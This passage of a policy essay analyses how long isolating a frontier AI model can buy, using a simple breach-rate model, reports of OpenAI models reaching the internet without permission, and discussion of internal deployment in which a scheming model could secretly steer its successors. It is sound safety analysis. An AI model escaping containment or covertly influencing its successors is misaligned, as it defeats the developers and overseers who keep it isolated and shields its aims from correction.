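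AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Its simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so their real ability may be slightly higher than the tests showed.

Open models don't have to reach the frontier to cause harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment with GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes in the source code that users had not yet received as updates. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

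Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

Governments have so far not restricted open releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

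Theft would remove the lag, since a thief who copies the weights has an equal model that day. Even if nobody steals the model or catches up, the company that owns it has a reason to end the isolation, because the company earns most of its money from models that customers can connect to their own systems. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after it announced that the model's cyber skills might be critical. In Raschka's figures, no open-weight model has caught up with the frontier that quickly.

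### A simple model of contained time

In this illustrative model, a developer isolates a new AI system. The time this buys ends at the first of three events: a breach, the appearance of an equally capable rival system that nobody has isolated, or the developer's decision to connect its own system. Breaches happen at random, at a constant rate of *h* per year. The other two events have known dates, and the earlier one comes *T* years after isolation begins.

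The chance that no breach has happened by time *t* is e^(−*ht*). Adding this up over the whole period from 0 to *T* gives the expected contained time in years:

(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*

A 30% chance of a breach in one year means e^(−*h*) is 0.7, so *h* is about 0.357. If the rival is six months behind and the owner does not connect the model sooner, *T* is 0.5. The expected time is then 0.458 years, or about 5.5 months.

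| Breach rate | Rival's model or owner's decision arrives after | Expected contained time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance in a year | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| Half that rate | 6 months | 5.7 months |
| 30% chance in a year | 12 months | 10.1 months |
| 30% chance in a year | 3 months | 2.9 months |
| Four a year on average | 6 months | 2.6 months |

Halving the breach rate adds only about a week, and even a perfect barrier would add only about 15 days, because the rival arrives after six months anyway. If the rival were a year behind instead, the developer would gain more than four and a half months, so by this measure slower rivals help far more than stronger containment.

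But the time gained is a poor measure of containment's value. Halving the breach rate also cuts the chance of a breach during the six months from about 16% to under 9%. If a breach means an attack on hospital records, that reduction is worth much more than an extra week.

The result also depends on breaches being rare. A rate of four a year is closer to OpenAI's experience in 2026, when its models got onto the internet without permission in May, July and September. At that rate, halving the number of breaches adds about five weeks.

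The owner's decision can matter more than either of the other events. An owner that plans to connect its model after three months gets about 2.9 months of containment, whether its nearest rival is six months or ten years behind.

The model is too pessimistic in two ways. It treats every breach as final, although OpenAI closed the gaps and resumed containment after each of its breaches. Only the loss of the weights would be final. It also assumes that isolation is pointless once a rival has an equally capable AI model. That is roughly right if the danger is skills that anyone could misuse, but if it is the aims of one particular AI model, isolating that model still prevents the harm it would do.

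The measured lags also begin only when a closed model becomes public, but a developer can isolate a model during training, possibly months earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models.

### Closed to outsiders, open to its owner

Containment tends to prolong the period in which only the developer can use a model, because a model that only staff use is easier to isolate. Isolation doesn't strictly require this, since a developer can cut a model off from outside networks and still let outside evaluators examine it.

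More than a year before the Hugging Face breach, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined the dangers of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper for Apollo Research. They expected the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and some perhaps only there. A system used only by staff may have weaker safeguards than a public product and wider access to the company's computers. The company is also likely to use it for its most valuable work, developing more AI.

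They concentrate on two dangers. The first is a scheming model, which secretly pursues its own aims. If the company lets it help build its successors, it could gather resources and influence how those successors turn out without anyone noticing. The second is that a company whose models speed up its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else and accumulate power that outsiders would not see. Apollo Research's shorter summary of the work adds that a small group, or even one person, might use such systems against an elected government.

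The July breach supports part of this account, since most of it came from an internal research model that the public learned of only because of the attack. It provides no evidence either way about a company seizing power.

A model kept off external networks can still write code for the next model, and its owner can still profit from the results. Using the model this way also shortens the time that isolation is supposed to give safety researchers. If the model helps its owner finish a more capable one in three months instead of six, researchers have half as long before they must start again.

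Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a rule against this use in a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026). Under the rule, the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no company could use its lead to get further ahead. Howard accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. He doesn't want AI progress to slow down, and offered the rule as a test for companies that say they do.

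The rule would spread power more evenly, but it would probably not stop frontier models from improving. One of the other companies could use the leading model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that company, the old leader would be free to continue, and the lead would keep passing from company to company. General access would also end the model's isolation. The restriction on using a model to build its successor works without general access, though. A developer could promise not to use a contained model for this purpose until it has finished examining the model, and outside assessors could check that it kept the promise.

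Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objects to secrecy in general. After the breach, he said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He wants people to work on it in the open, with broad access to AI for every defender. His argument has some force because Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did and used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. But Hugging Face hosts open models, so it also has a business interest in them.

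In the same Next Web article, a critic named Papadatos replies that Delangue overstates what open models can do for defence, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. This reply seems right about publishing the weights of the most capable hacking models, because the developer can't take them back if defenders are too slow. It is weaker as an argument against giving defenders supervised access, which a developer can withdraw.

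In a cybersecurity plan published in April, OpenAI opposed both unrestricted release and a system in which only a few selected organisations have frontier cyber capabilities. For containment, this middle position means isolating models during training and then letting vetted defenders use the finished versions, though the company still decides who counts as a defender.

Stix and colleagues propose remedies that would keep the model inside and let more people see what happens to it. Companies would test for scheming before staff use a model, limit which employees can use it and for what, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. They would also share information on the model's abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies and plan with them for emergencies. After the July breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute made a similar demand in a post quoted by Common Dreams,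 saying that governments need to see what companies are building and can't rely on tests just before release.

Somebody still has to decide how fast to proceed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes to opponents of a slowdown that it would give some group of people a way to steer events, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He proposes looking for the best way to do it. This is a reasonable but partial answer, because a company that races ahead also makes the choice for everyone else. But it leaves open who should be in the group, and a company that isolates its own model on its own terms has already given itself that role.

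### What the time has to be used for

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses "containment" to mean cutting off an AI system that has already escaped human control from the networks, computers and power it depends on, which is more drastic than ordinary isolation. He warns that relaxing containment without removing the threat brings back the original conditions. This also applies to ordinary isolation. A developer that isolates a model for six months, learns nothing about it and then connects it has delayed the model's use without reducing the risk.

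The model above also gives the chance that a project will finish before containment ends. If the yearly chance of a breach is 30% and the rival is six months behind, a three-month project has about a 91% chance of finishing in time. A seven-month project has no chance, because the rival catches up first, but its chance rises to about 81% if the rival is a year behind. Developers should therefore start with work that they can finish in weeks, and a research programme that needs years can't depend on the isolation of any one model.

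The developer first has to examine the contained model, which nobody can do properly before the model exists. It has to find out whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether retraining changes this. It should write down beforehand what results would justify connecting the model, because after several expensive months almost any result may look good enough. These criteria would fit naturally in the safety documents that OpenAI has proposed requiring before a training run continues. If the model fails, the developer has to be willing to retrain it or keep it isolated, even while a competitor sells something similar.

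People outside the developer also need some of the time that containment buys. The Firefox experiment suggests that software makers should shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, since a cheap open model can already exploit that gap. Organizations such as hospitals need someone to install the updates. If the developer uses its contained model to find thousands of flaws and nobody repairs them, the head start is wasted.

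Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing for failure. He wants automatic cut-offs for AI accidents, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls, and physical controls that let people shut down energy systems quickly. He also wants backup supplies of food, medicine and power, so that a government could order a drastic shutdown without causing another disaster. He considers this work politically easier than a slowdown. Much of it would take longer than six months, but it would remain useful after any particular model had been connected to outside networks, stolen or overtaken.

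In the model, the largest gain came from a rival being further behind, and a single developer can do little about that. Pachocki, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Cotra likewise wants the same rules for all companies.

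Such rules would have to cover both how well developers isolate a model and for how long. If every company must meet the same test before connecting a model, none of them falls behind by waiting for the results. Without a common test, each company has to guess how long its rivals will wait, and the least patient one determines when the rest connect their models. Open-weight developers would have to meet the same test before publishing a model, since no one could enforce it afterwards.
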